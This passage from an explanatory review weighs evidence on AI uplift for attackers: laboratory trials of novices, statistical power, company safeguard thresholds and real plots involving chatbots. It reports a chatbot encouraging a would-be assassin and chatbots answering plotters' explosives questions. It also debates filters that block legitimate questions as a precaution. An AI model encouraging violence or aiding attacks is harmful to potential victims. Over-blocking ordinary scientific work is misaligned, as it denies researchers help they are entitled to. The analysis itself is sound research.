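Some participants may have made wrong choices because they left out information the model needed or ignored good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed badly on poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. Hands-on skill also mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

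It is not clear whether Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the internet-only group in the same way. Fourteen people in that group completed the task without AI advice. Unless someone recodes their failures too, the new figures can help explain why AI users failed, but they can't show whether bad advice left them worse off than people who had only a search engine.

### What newer models might change

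Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely for DNA assembly, where wrong choices eliminated about half of the AI users who had requested materials. Better advice might make less difference in cell culture, where many novices without AI already succeeded.

Newer models still make mistakes in laboratory advice. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2% of the available points, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Scores remained below the maximum even when only the best of ten attempts at each task was counted.

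These scores don't measure how often an experiment would fail, because a model can lose points for omissions that don't ruin the work. The tasks also involve adapting procedures, which Jia and colleagues count among the skills that take longer to learn. A model that adapts procedures unreliably could still guide a novice through a standard procedure with standard equipment.

Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere, although they use it a great deal, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Scientists already have the basic skills that novices lack, so their experience is only indirect evidence about novices.

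As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best measurement of hands-on uplift comes from trials of models more than a year old.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

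The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts that 30% of novices would succeed in eight weeks with only the internet and 40% would with AI. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain. Still, the virologists underestimated how much training their work takes, though specialists might be expected to overestimate it.

The virologists did better on the relative effect of AI. Their two median forecasts imply a risk ratio of about 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2. A group can therefore predict roughly how much AI multiplies the number of novices who succeed, even if its forecast of that number is badly wrong.

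Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, either deliberately or by accident. They defined a major outbreak as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

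Such a small change is reasonable because the estimate includes laboratory accidents and attacks by experts or states, which don't depend on whether a novice can learn laboratory work from a chatbot. The forecasters also disagreed with one another far more than they changed their own estimates. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second survey, after the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results.

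Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial with a different result, in which 25% of novices completed the core tasks with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to slightly more than double the risk. In Righetti's scenario, too, the number of capable people grows faster than the risk of an epidemic.

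The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range for an untested generation of models. The forecasters answered before the reanalysis of DNA assembly appeared. If better advice doubled the number of people who completed that task, and the number who completed all three core tasks rose in proportion, about 10% of the AI group would succeed. This rough estimate for 2026 is close to the median forecast for 2030.

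## What the trials can and cannot detect

If newer models raised the share of novices who complete all three core tasks to 10%, a repeat of the Active Site trial would probably miss the change. With 76 people in each group, about four would succeed without AI, at a rate of 5%, and about eight would succeed with AI, at a rate of 10%. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such groups by about three people, so the trial could easily find a difference of one or seven instead of four.

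### Statistical power

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will find a significant difference if AI really has an effect of a given size. Researchers typically aim for 80% power at the usual 5% threshold for significance, counting gaps in either direction. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

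The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A gap counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the variation due to chance. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of trials to reach that mark. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives these numbers:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
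|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 75 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |

The Active Site trial had 153 participants, enough to detect a fourfold rise from a 5% success rate, but it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which makes a gain easier to detect. Even so, they calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% of people to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

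Written trials can use fewer participants because graders score each plan on a scale, which gives more information than a pass or a fail. But nobody knows how a gain in points would affect the success of actual attacks.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level for new claims, 0.5% instead of 5%. At that level, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% would take more than 700 people per group. The stricter level reduces false alarms, but in a trial of the same size it also makes a real danger easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

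The Los Alamos researchers doubt that trials of this kind should aim for statistical power. They argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers would learn more by recording in detail how AI helps or hinders each person. A later analysis of the Active Site trial partly supports this view. Rodriguez and colleagues found the bad advice on DNA assembly by reading participants' conversations with the models, and the success counts would not have revealed it. But any estimate of risk requires knowing how many more people succeed with AI, and descriptions of how it helps do not provide that number.

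Their advice on choosing a task is easier to reconcile with statistical requirements. They found their own task too easy, so they recommend one that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete. This works well if AI has a large effect, but if it only raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, the trial needs thousands of people. They also suggest dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that each participant provides more data. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, anyone who failed at cell culture could not attempt virus production.

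### How a trial differs from an attack

Even a trial with thousands of participants would differ from a real attack. Some differences make success more common in the trial than in reality, and others make it rarer. A bias that affects both groups equally may not distort the comparison between them.

Volunteers have less reason to persist than someone committed to violence. Active Site's participants were conscientious, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but they were working for an hourly wage, so in this respect the trial understates how often a determined person would succeed. However, most of them were undergraduates in the Boston area, who may learn faster than the average attacker. Motivation could bias the measured uplift in either direction, because a determined person would also get more out of a search engine. In the Amazon experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave participants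 a one-page life history of the attacker they were to imagine being. This probably made the plans more realistic, but it couldn't give participants an attacker's motivation.

Supplying the laboratory and materials makes success more common in both groups than it would be outside the trial. As in the chain model, leaving out a step that AI doesn't affect exaggerates the absolute difference but not the risk ratio. If AI helped people obtain equipment, the trial would understate the total uplift.

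Participants also had no reason to fear arrest, so they could leave their work on the bench overnight and ask for materials without inventing a story. An attacker has to do the same work in secret, so the trial again overstates how likely an attacker is to succeed. It also does not show whether using AI would help someone stay hidden or would leave a record that helps the police.

The time limit lowers success rates in both groups. The organisers released the tasks on different dates, so participants had less than eight weeks for the later ones. The limit's effect on measured uplift depends on what participants would have done with more time. AI users succeeded at cell culture sooner, and a deadline can make faster work look like greater capability. With another two months, the internet-only group might have caught up, or the AI users who had made more progress on the harder tasks might have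 finished them.

Participants' inexperience with AI probably makes the measured uplift too small. They had only brief training, and their use of the models over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words). Righetti points out in a February 2026 essay for METR that outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Attackers can be inexperienced too, but they have longer to learn, and more people use AI every year.

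The baseline has become harder to define because an ordinary web search now returns answers written by AI. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers for the internet-only group, so they compared AI with an internet that most people no longer use. That is the right comparison for measuring the effect of AI as a whole. To measure what one new model adds, the comparison group should have the AI tools already available, and the uplift would usually be smaller.

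Keeping a comparison group from using AI is also difficult. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted occasionally using AI tools, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Wider use would make a real effect harder to detect. If 10% of a comparison group secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group did, a doubling from 5% to 10% would look like a rise from 5.5% to 10%, and detecting it would take about 550 people per group instead of 430.

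Finally, the models change while the trial is running. Participants in the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result reflects a mixture of models, mostly the older ones. The guidelines recommend fixing the version so that the result clearly applies to a single model, but letting participants switch is closer to what an attacker would do. With either design, the models are out of date by the time the results appear. Newer models give better laboratory advice, so the published figure probably understates current uplift.

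### Novices or experts

The main argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that one adult in a million would try to cause mass casualties, in a country with 100 million adults of whom 100,000 are trained biologists. The expected number of attackers is about 100 without training and 0.1 with it. Trained attackers would have to be about a thousand times as likely to succeed as untrained ones for both groups to carry out the same number of successful attacks.

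Novices may well be the wrong people to test when a weapon is difficult to make. Some biosecurity researchers argue that people with partial training will become dangerous first, because they know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that a model could supply. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes employed trained scientists, and the Justice Department blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a professional scientist. If these researchers are right, a trial in which novices succeed would be a late warning, because the same models would already have been helping more capable people for some time.

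Both arguments can be right. Once AI can guide a novice through the work, the source of most attacks would depend on how many people are in each group, but the earliest warning would come from a trial of the group that becomes capable first. Righetti's estimates for a lone attacker are consistent with this, because people without doctorates make most of the capable attempts only once the AI coach is available.

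For chemical, biological and radiological attacks, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about complete beginners, or about graduates, who might need less help.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five real-world cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases give only weak support to the view that trained people matter most, because scientists are the people most likely to ask specialised questions for innocent reasons, and research that could support a weapon is not evidence that anyone wanted one.

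Experts are harder to test because there are fewer of them, their time costs more, and a researcher with three years of experience is very different from one with twenty. A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Each participant does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them use AI first. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.8, a crossover trial needs only a tenth as many participants as a trial with separate groups, though each does twice the work. The difficulty is finding two tasks that are equally hard but different enough that doing one doesn't teach people how to do the other.

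The order in which participants work with and without the model also matters. In the Amazon experiment, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from a second day's work. Amazon's criteria guard against this by also requiring a gain in plans written from scratch.

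Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial comparing trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without AI. Anthropic's trials with biologists tested only written work. The trials also haven't tested whether a novice could design an experiment with AI and pay trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) argues that outsourcing the work would remove most of the obstacles that defeated Active Site's novices. However, the company hired could refuse the order or report the customer, so a realistic trial would have to include the company's checks.

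OpenAI has tested part of this arrangement without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that an outside firm measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results. Such a test can show whether a model needs a skilled user, but a simulation may leave out the equipment problems and contamination that spoil real experiments.

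There is even less controlled evidence about conventional attacks, although most terrorists use guns and bombs. The uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues review all concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They did not look for trials on guns, bombs or drones, so some may exist, but none has received nearly as much attention as the biological trials. The Government Accountability Office's test did cover a bombing, but it had no comparison group. Researchers could run a written trial on conventional attacks much as they have on biological ones. A practical trial would be harder. In biology, researchers can test many of the same techniques on harmless organisms, but a realistic test of bomb-making would come close to teaching participants how to make a bomb.

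### What more trials would take

In an essay, Righetti draws lessons from helping to run the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can recruit participants, get ethical approval and keep a laboratory running for weeks. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, even though models overtake such tests within months.

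The average cost was about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial large enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would cost about $10.7 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure would be lower.

A bigger problem is that companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. Righetti counted four new frontier models during the trial. He therefore proposes running a separate series of trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using their results to check the quicker tests that companies run before every release. If a trial found serious uplift, companies would tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

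Running small trials twice a year would not solve the problem of statistical power. With 75 people per group, it would take six trials, or three years, to recruit enough participants to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, and by then the first and last trials would have tested very different models. But the trials could show fairly quickly if uplift had become large. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy.

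The proposal also fails, as Righetti accepts, where a company can't withdraw a model after release or where even a few months of elevated risk would be intolerable. Open-weight models can't be withdrawn, so the evidence on them has to come before release.

### How companies decide without an answer

Several AI companies have policies that set capability thresholds at which a model calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. A basic background might be an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The policy does not define "significantly" as a ratio or an absolute difference, so no trial result automatically shows that a model has reached the threshold.

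OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar threshold for meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for a separate threshold on novel weapons. A fixed baseline prevents a company from comparing each model only with the last one and finding only a small increase each time.

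In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's rules required these protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it did not know whether Opus 4 needed them, though it had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. The protections included filters that check requests and answers for weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

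Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. OpenAI also applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

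Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers of models above the novice threshold make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025, so another trial with a small or uncertain result for novices would be unlikely to change which safeguards it uses.

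Trials with novices provide even less evidence about the threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In the policy, such a team has millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from leading programmes. Testing for this would require experts and a way to judge designs that nobody can safely build.

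Companies disagree about whether to set the standard of evidence in advance. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, reasoning that they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Gupta and colleagues argue for setting measurable criteria before the data come in, so that nobody can reinterpret an awkward result afterwards. Such criteria proved useful in their own experiment, where the radiological result met Amazon's criteria for material uplift. The company therefore retrained the model, updated its filters and tested it again before wider release, and the second result did not meet the criteria.

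Fixed criteria can still be too lenient. Amazon requires a significant gain in both new and revised plans. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Anthropic's approach can include evidence that a fixed rule would exclude, but it relies more on the judgement of a company that wants to release its model.

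### The burden of proof

Critics can object that restricting AI whenever danger cannot be ruled out reverses the burden of proof. No trial can show that AI has exactly zero effect, so a company could justify restrictions indefinitely without producing evidence of harm. Anthropic's filters may also sometimes block legitimate questions, as the company acknowledges, and the people most affected are likely to be biologists and chemists doing ordinary work.

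Defenders of early safeguards reply that leaving a dangerous model unrestricted could do far more harm than restricting a safe one. If there is a 10% chance that a model would give serious help to attackers, and safeguards would prevent the resulting harm, they are worthwhile as long as that harm would be more than nine times as great as the harm from unnecessary restrictions. For a weapon that could kill thousands, it probably would be. Regulators already require the makers of medicines and aircraft to show that their products are safe. Righetti adds that good filters take months to build, so a company can't wait for an alarming trial result before it starts. Safeguards are also easier to undo than an attack, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it might relax those on Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

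This reply justifies caution while the evidence is poor, but it is no reason not to gather better evidence. A company can't prove that uplift is zero, but it can say how large an increase would worry it and run a trial big enough to rule out an increase of that size. If AI truly had no effect and 5% of each group succeeded, a trial with about 60 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of ten percentage points or more, using a one-sided 95% limit. Ruling out a rise of five points would take about 240 people per group, and two points nearly 1,500. The Active Site trial could rule out only a rise of more than about seven points, so its results are consistent with AI having doubled the number of novices who succeeded.

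## AI use in plots by individuals and small cells

People who plan real attacks have the motive that trial volunteers lack, and police sometimes recover the questions that attackers asked a chatbot. Those questions show which problems attackers take to AI, but they are weaker evidence about uplift because nobody can rerun a plot without the chatbot. Judging whether AI mattered in a case requires knowing what the person asked, whether the answer was easy to find elsewhere, whether it was correct, and whether the attack would have gone differently without AI.

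### Counting the plots

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a study of twelve violent plots in which the plotters had help from chatbots. The study focuses on Europe and North America. It covers attack preparation and excludes the many sympathisers who use AI only for propaganda.

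The study also mentions "at least eleven" plots in the two regions since the start of 2025. That figure is a minimum for those regions and that period, so it doesn't conflict with the dataset of twelve plots the researchers analysed.

ICCT's count of a dozen plots involving AI, across two regions in almost two years, gives only modest support to its description of AI as "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities". ASIS International reports 45 completed, foiled and failed attacks in the European Union in 2025 alone, so the plots ICCT counted are a small minority. The true number involving AI is probably higher, since police don't always look for AI use or publish what they find.

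Tech Against Terrorism keeps a wider list, which includes mass violence as well as terrorism. By July 2026, the organisation had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. The link shows that someone involved in the violence had used AI, but not that the AI made a difference.

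The size of any such list depends on what its compilers count as political violence. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, the following month. It also includes the killing of doctoral students at the University of South Florida, a case in which someone reportedly asked ChatGPT about concealing the crime. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) discusses three of the best-known cases from early 2025 and doubts that at least two were clearly terrorism.

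In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe how plotters in their database used AI. Some sought information, such as how to avoid detection or make explosives. Others generated images of the planned attack or refined their tactics in conversation with AI, getting advice tailored to their circumstances. An image may strengthen a plotter's resolve, but it teaches them little. Getting tailored advice is closer to what Islamic State's remote coaches offered, and is the use most likely to lower the skill floor.

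### The New Delhi explosion

On 10 November 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed the driver, Umer Un Nabi, and 11 other people, and injured 29 (The Week, 2026). In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed a 7,500-page chargesheet against ten people, including Nabi. IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case* lists several doctors among them, and Nabi had been an assistant professor of medicine. The chargesheet contains the agency's allegations, not a court's findings.

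According to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*, Jasir Bilal Wani, whom the agency calls the cell's "in-house engineer", allegedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to research how to make rockets and improvised bombs. He then allegedly built rocket-borne bombs and tested them in a forest with other members. The tests show that he built something, but not that ChatGPT's advice was correct. He may not have needed it, since he was evidently also learning from YouTube.

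A car bomb, not a rocket, killed people in New Delhi. ChatGPT may still have contributed, because Wani's alleged research covered improvised bombs in general. But the cell had other advantages. Nabi had allegedly begun reviving the militant group and training recruits in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. The members included highly educated people, and Wani stayed several times at the university where Nabi taught. Officials quoted by Telangana Today (2026) called the cell's bomb-making "almost laboratory-grade". A cell like this would probably have learned a good deal with only a search engine. ChatGPT may have saved the cell time, but the public evidence doesn't show that the bombing depended on ChatGPT.

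AI also doesn't explain the timing. The chargesheet alleges that the cell had not fixed a date and that Nabi panicked after police made several arrests in Srinagar.

Some accounts nevertheless treat the attackers' use of AI as a cause of the deaths. The OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, states that the misuse of ChatGPT "directly contributed" to the deaths. It also states that the attackers used rocket bombs and armed drones, which contradicts the chargesheet's account of a car bomb. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view, but a researcher who counted incidents from the database would still record New Delhi as a case in which AI caused deaths. The case has also entered the public debate about testing AI models. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*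 (2026) reported it alongside the launch of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. If the organisation's tally includes New Delhi, the attack accounts for up to a sixth of the deaths in that tally.

### Las Vegas and other attacks

The Las Vegas case has a better public record because police released some of the attacker's prompts. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel. He killed himself at the scene, and nobody else died. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports that some of ChatGPT's answers were crucial to his planning. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 886* says he reportedly looked for publicly available information on explosives, ammunition and the rules on fireworks.

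Both descriptions can be accurate, since a fact can be essential to a plan and still take only a minute to find with a search engine. The vehicle exploded, so any mistakes in the advice did not prevent that. But a soldier with Livelsberger's training is a poor test of whether AI helps beginners. He could probably have found the same information himself, so the outcome would most likely have been similar without ChatGPT.

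The man who bombed the Palm Springs clinic allegedly researched explosives with a chatbot. Prosecutors also alleged that an associate shipped him a large quantity of a chemical used to make them. As with the Sydney plane plot, someone else supplied part of what the attacker needed, so a successful explosion can't show how much the instructions helped.

In June 2025, police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. According to Wells, he said he had "used AI" to help make it. A suspect's statement is weaker evidence than a recovered conversation, because suspects may exaggerate a chatbot's role to play down their own.

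Several other attackers used weapons that require little or no instruction. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three girls at a school after allegedly producing a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Two months earlier, a teenager in Israel consulted ChatGPT before an attempted stabbing, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). A chatbot could have helped these attackers choose a time or place, or made them feel more committed, but it probably did not give them an ability they lacked.

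### Two foiled plots

In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning", and ICCT opens its study with the case. The police have kept the details secret, and without the conversations, nobody outside the investigation can judge whether the AI's advice was correct or hard to find elsewhere.

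An older British plot has a fuller court record. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend, and the court that convicted him of treason heard that the chatbot had encouraged him. This was bad advice even for his own purpose, because he had little chance of getting past the guards. Any effect the chatbot had was on his willingness to attack rather than his ability to do so.

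### Two readings of the cases

Wells concluded in September 2025 that no public case seemed to show AI giving attackers a capability they would have struggled to get without it. He compared terrorists with organised criminals, who quickly adopted AI for fraud, forged identity documents and cybercrime. The tools are cheap and easy to use, so a lack of skill or money can't easily explain why terrorists have been slower. They may have been slower because AI offers them less. Wells wrote before the New Delhi explosion, but what is publicly known about that case does not clearly contradict his conclusion.

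Other sceptics accept that AI makes attackers more efficient but doubt that it gives them new abilities. Attackers could already study a target from home using maps and photographs, and a chatbot mainly speeds this up. A tool may also seem more useful than it is. Like Cronin, these sceptics think terrorists usually prefer cheap, simple technology, such as a gadget sold to motorists that the Provisional IRA used. They also think exaggerated warnings do harm by diverting money and attention from more likely attacks. They point out that fear of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction helped politicians make the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

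Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense. Brobst agrees that conventional attacks are much more likely than exotic ones, but notes that guns and explosives already kill thousands of people a year, and that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons why attacks fail. If AI corrects ordinary mistakes, many people could die even if no one gains a new kind of weapon. Brobst therefore wants AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

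The mechanism is plausible, but Brobst's historical comparisons don't support it well. He contrasts the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 with the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, and attributes the difference to better access to information. But the Boston brothers had the internet, while the Oklahoma City bombers relied on military training, printed manuals and a novel. Their military training and easier access to materials, before the government tightened controls, seem likelier explanations. His comparison of the San Bernardino shooting with the Paris attacks, both in 2015, is also weak because the groups differed in size, and a chatbot could help people plan but could not supply more attackers. A married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, while a large team that included fighters trained in Syria killed 130 in Paris.

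The sceptics and Brobst disagree less about the facts than about how large an effect has to be to matter. EU countries reported 58 attacks in 2024, of which 34 (59%) were completed. If AI had raised that share to 65%, about 38 would have been completed. The four extra attacks could kill people, but chance alone typically moves the yearly number by about four, so nobody looking at the totals would notice them. The totals therefore can't confirm or refute Brobst's fears.

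The likely size of the effect also depends on why the other 24 attacks were not completed. AI advice might prevent a failure caused by a faulty device, but it would be much less help to plotters whom the police had already discovered. The EU figure includes both kinds of failure, so better technical skills could not turn all 24 into completed attacks.

No case with a reasonably full public record clearly shows a beginner succeeding at a difficult attack because a chatbot corrected a mistake. This favours the sceptics for now. But such a case would be hard to recognise, because investigators would have to recover the conversation, identify the correction and show that the attacker would otherwise have failed. Brobst's modest improvements could therefore occur several times before anyone documented one.

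### What quiet years can show

Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack to help from AI. How reassuring this is depends on how often one would expect such attacks.

If attacks of a given kind happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n years without an attack, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n.

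| Years without an attack | Upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 attacks a year |
| 3 | 1 attack a year |
| 10 | 3 attacks a decade |
| 30 | 1 attack a decade |

Three years without a mass-casualty attack are thus compatible with a true rate of one a year, which would be a disaster. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which lowers the upper bound only to three attacks every four years. Even that understates the possible risk from current chatbots, because early ones knew much less. Counting from April 2025, when OpenAI released the o3 model that outscored most virologists on practical questions, the upper bound is almost two attacks a year.

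These bounds are based only on the period without attacks. Such attacks were also very rare before AI, so the true rate is probably far below the bounds. But a large increase in a very small risk is hard to detect. If a certain kind of attack used to happen once every 30 years on average and AI made it ten times as frequent, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in three years.

The formula also assumes that investigators would recognise every attack that AI made possible. If they would recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. Attackers also need time to learn, obtain materials and prepare, so a capable model may contribute to no attacks in the first few years after it appears, even if it eventually contributes to one.

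Suppose investigators examined 12 plots and found that none had depended on AI. If the 12 were a random sample, the share of all such plots that depend on AI could still be as high as 22%. With 30 plots, that upper limit would be about 10%. Real collections are not random, because they include the cases that police discovered and chose to publicise.

The absence of an increase is more informative for common attacks than for rare ones. If AI had doubled the number of terrorist attacks in the European Union from 58 by 2025, there would have been about 116, but there were 45. Something else would have had to cut the number by more than half to hide an effect that large. Chance alone would produce a difference the size of the fall from 58 to 45 about a quarter of the time, so the fall is not evidence that AI makes attacks rarer.

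A warning can also become less credible if the attacks it describes do not occur for many years. In 2009, President Obama warned that terrorists could cause mass disruption with "a few key strokes on the computer". Nobody has since confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Seventeen years without one puts the upper bound on the rate of such attacks at about one every six years. Warnings about AI have not yet been tested for as long, and AI's abilities are changing much faster than this calculation assumes.

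### Chat logs and the police

A plotter who asks a chatbot for help may leave a written record of what they wanted to do and when. The Las Vegas police used such records to reconstruct how Livelsberger had prepared. In a prosecution, a conversation about a target can be stronger evidence of intent than a list of web searches, because users often explain why they are asking.

These records can prevent an attack only if someone acts on them in time. In February 2026, a shooter who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT carried out a deadly school attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* says OpenAI did not contact local police, despite recommendations from its safety team. The case suggests a company can sometimes see warning signs, whether or not the chatbot made the attacker more capable.

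Reporting every worrying conversation would overwhelm the police. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would produce 90 correct reports and about 100,000 false ones. Human reviewers can discard many of the false reports, but they will sometimes discard a real warning. Brobst wants companies to work with the authorities to identify suspicious accounts even when the conversations break no rules. That might catch more plotters, but it would expose more innocent people to investigation. CSIS expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism and to increase the risks of surveillance.

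Chat logs could cancel some of AI's benefit to an attacker by raising the risk of arrest. Suppose that without AI a plotter has a 20% chance of arrest before the attack and, if still free, a 50% chance of making the plan work. The overall chance of success is 40% (0.8 × 0.5). If AI raises the chance of making the plan work to 60% but the logs raise the chance of arrest to 35%, the overall chance falls slightly to 39% (0.65 × 0.6), even though the plotter has become more capable.

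Plotters who use company-run chatbots are easier to catch than those who run open-weight models on their own computers, so they are probably overrepresented in known cases. If careful plotters move to open-weight models, the number of known cases could fall even as AI becomes more useful to plotters.

Police usually release only short extracts from attackers' conversations with chatbots. Researchers could learn much more about the known cases from the full conversations. They could put the same questions to a search engine, ask experts whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and compare the advice with what the attacker did. Publishing the full conversations would give other attackers instructions, so independent researchers would need confidential access to them.

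## AI use by organised armed groups

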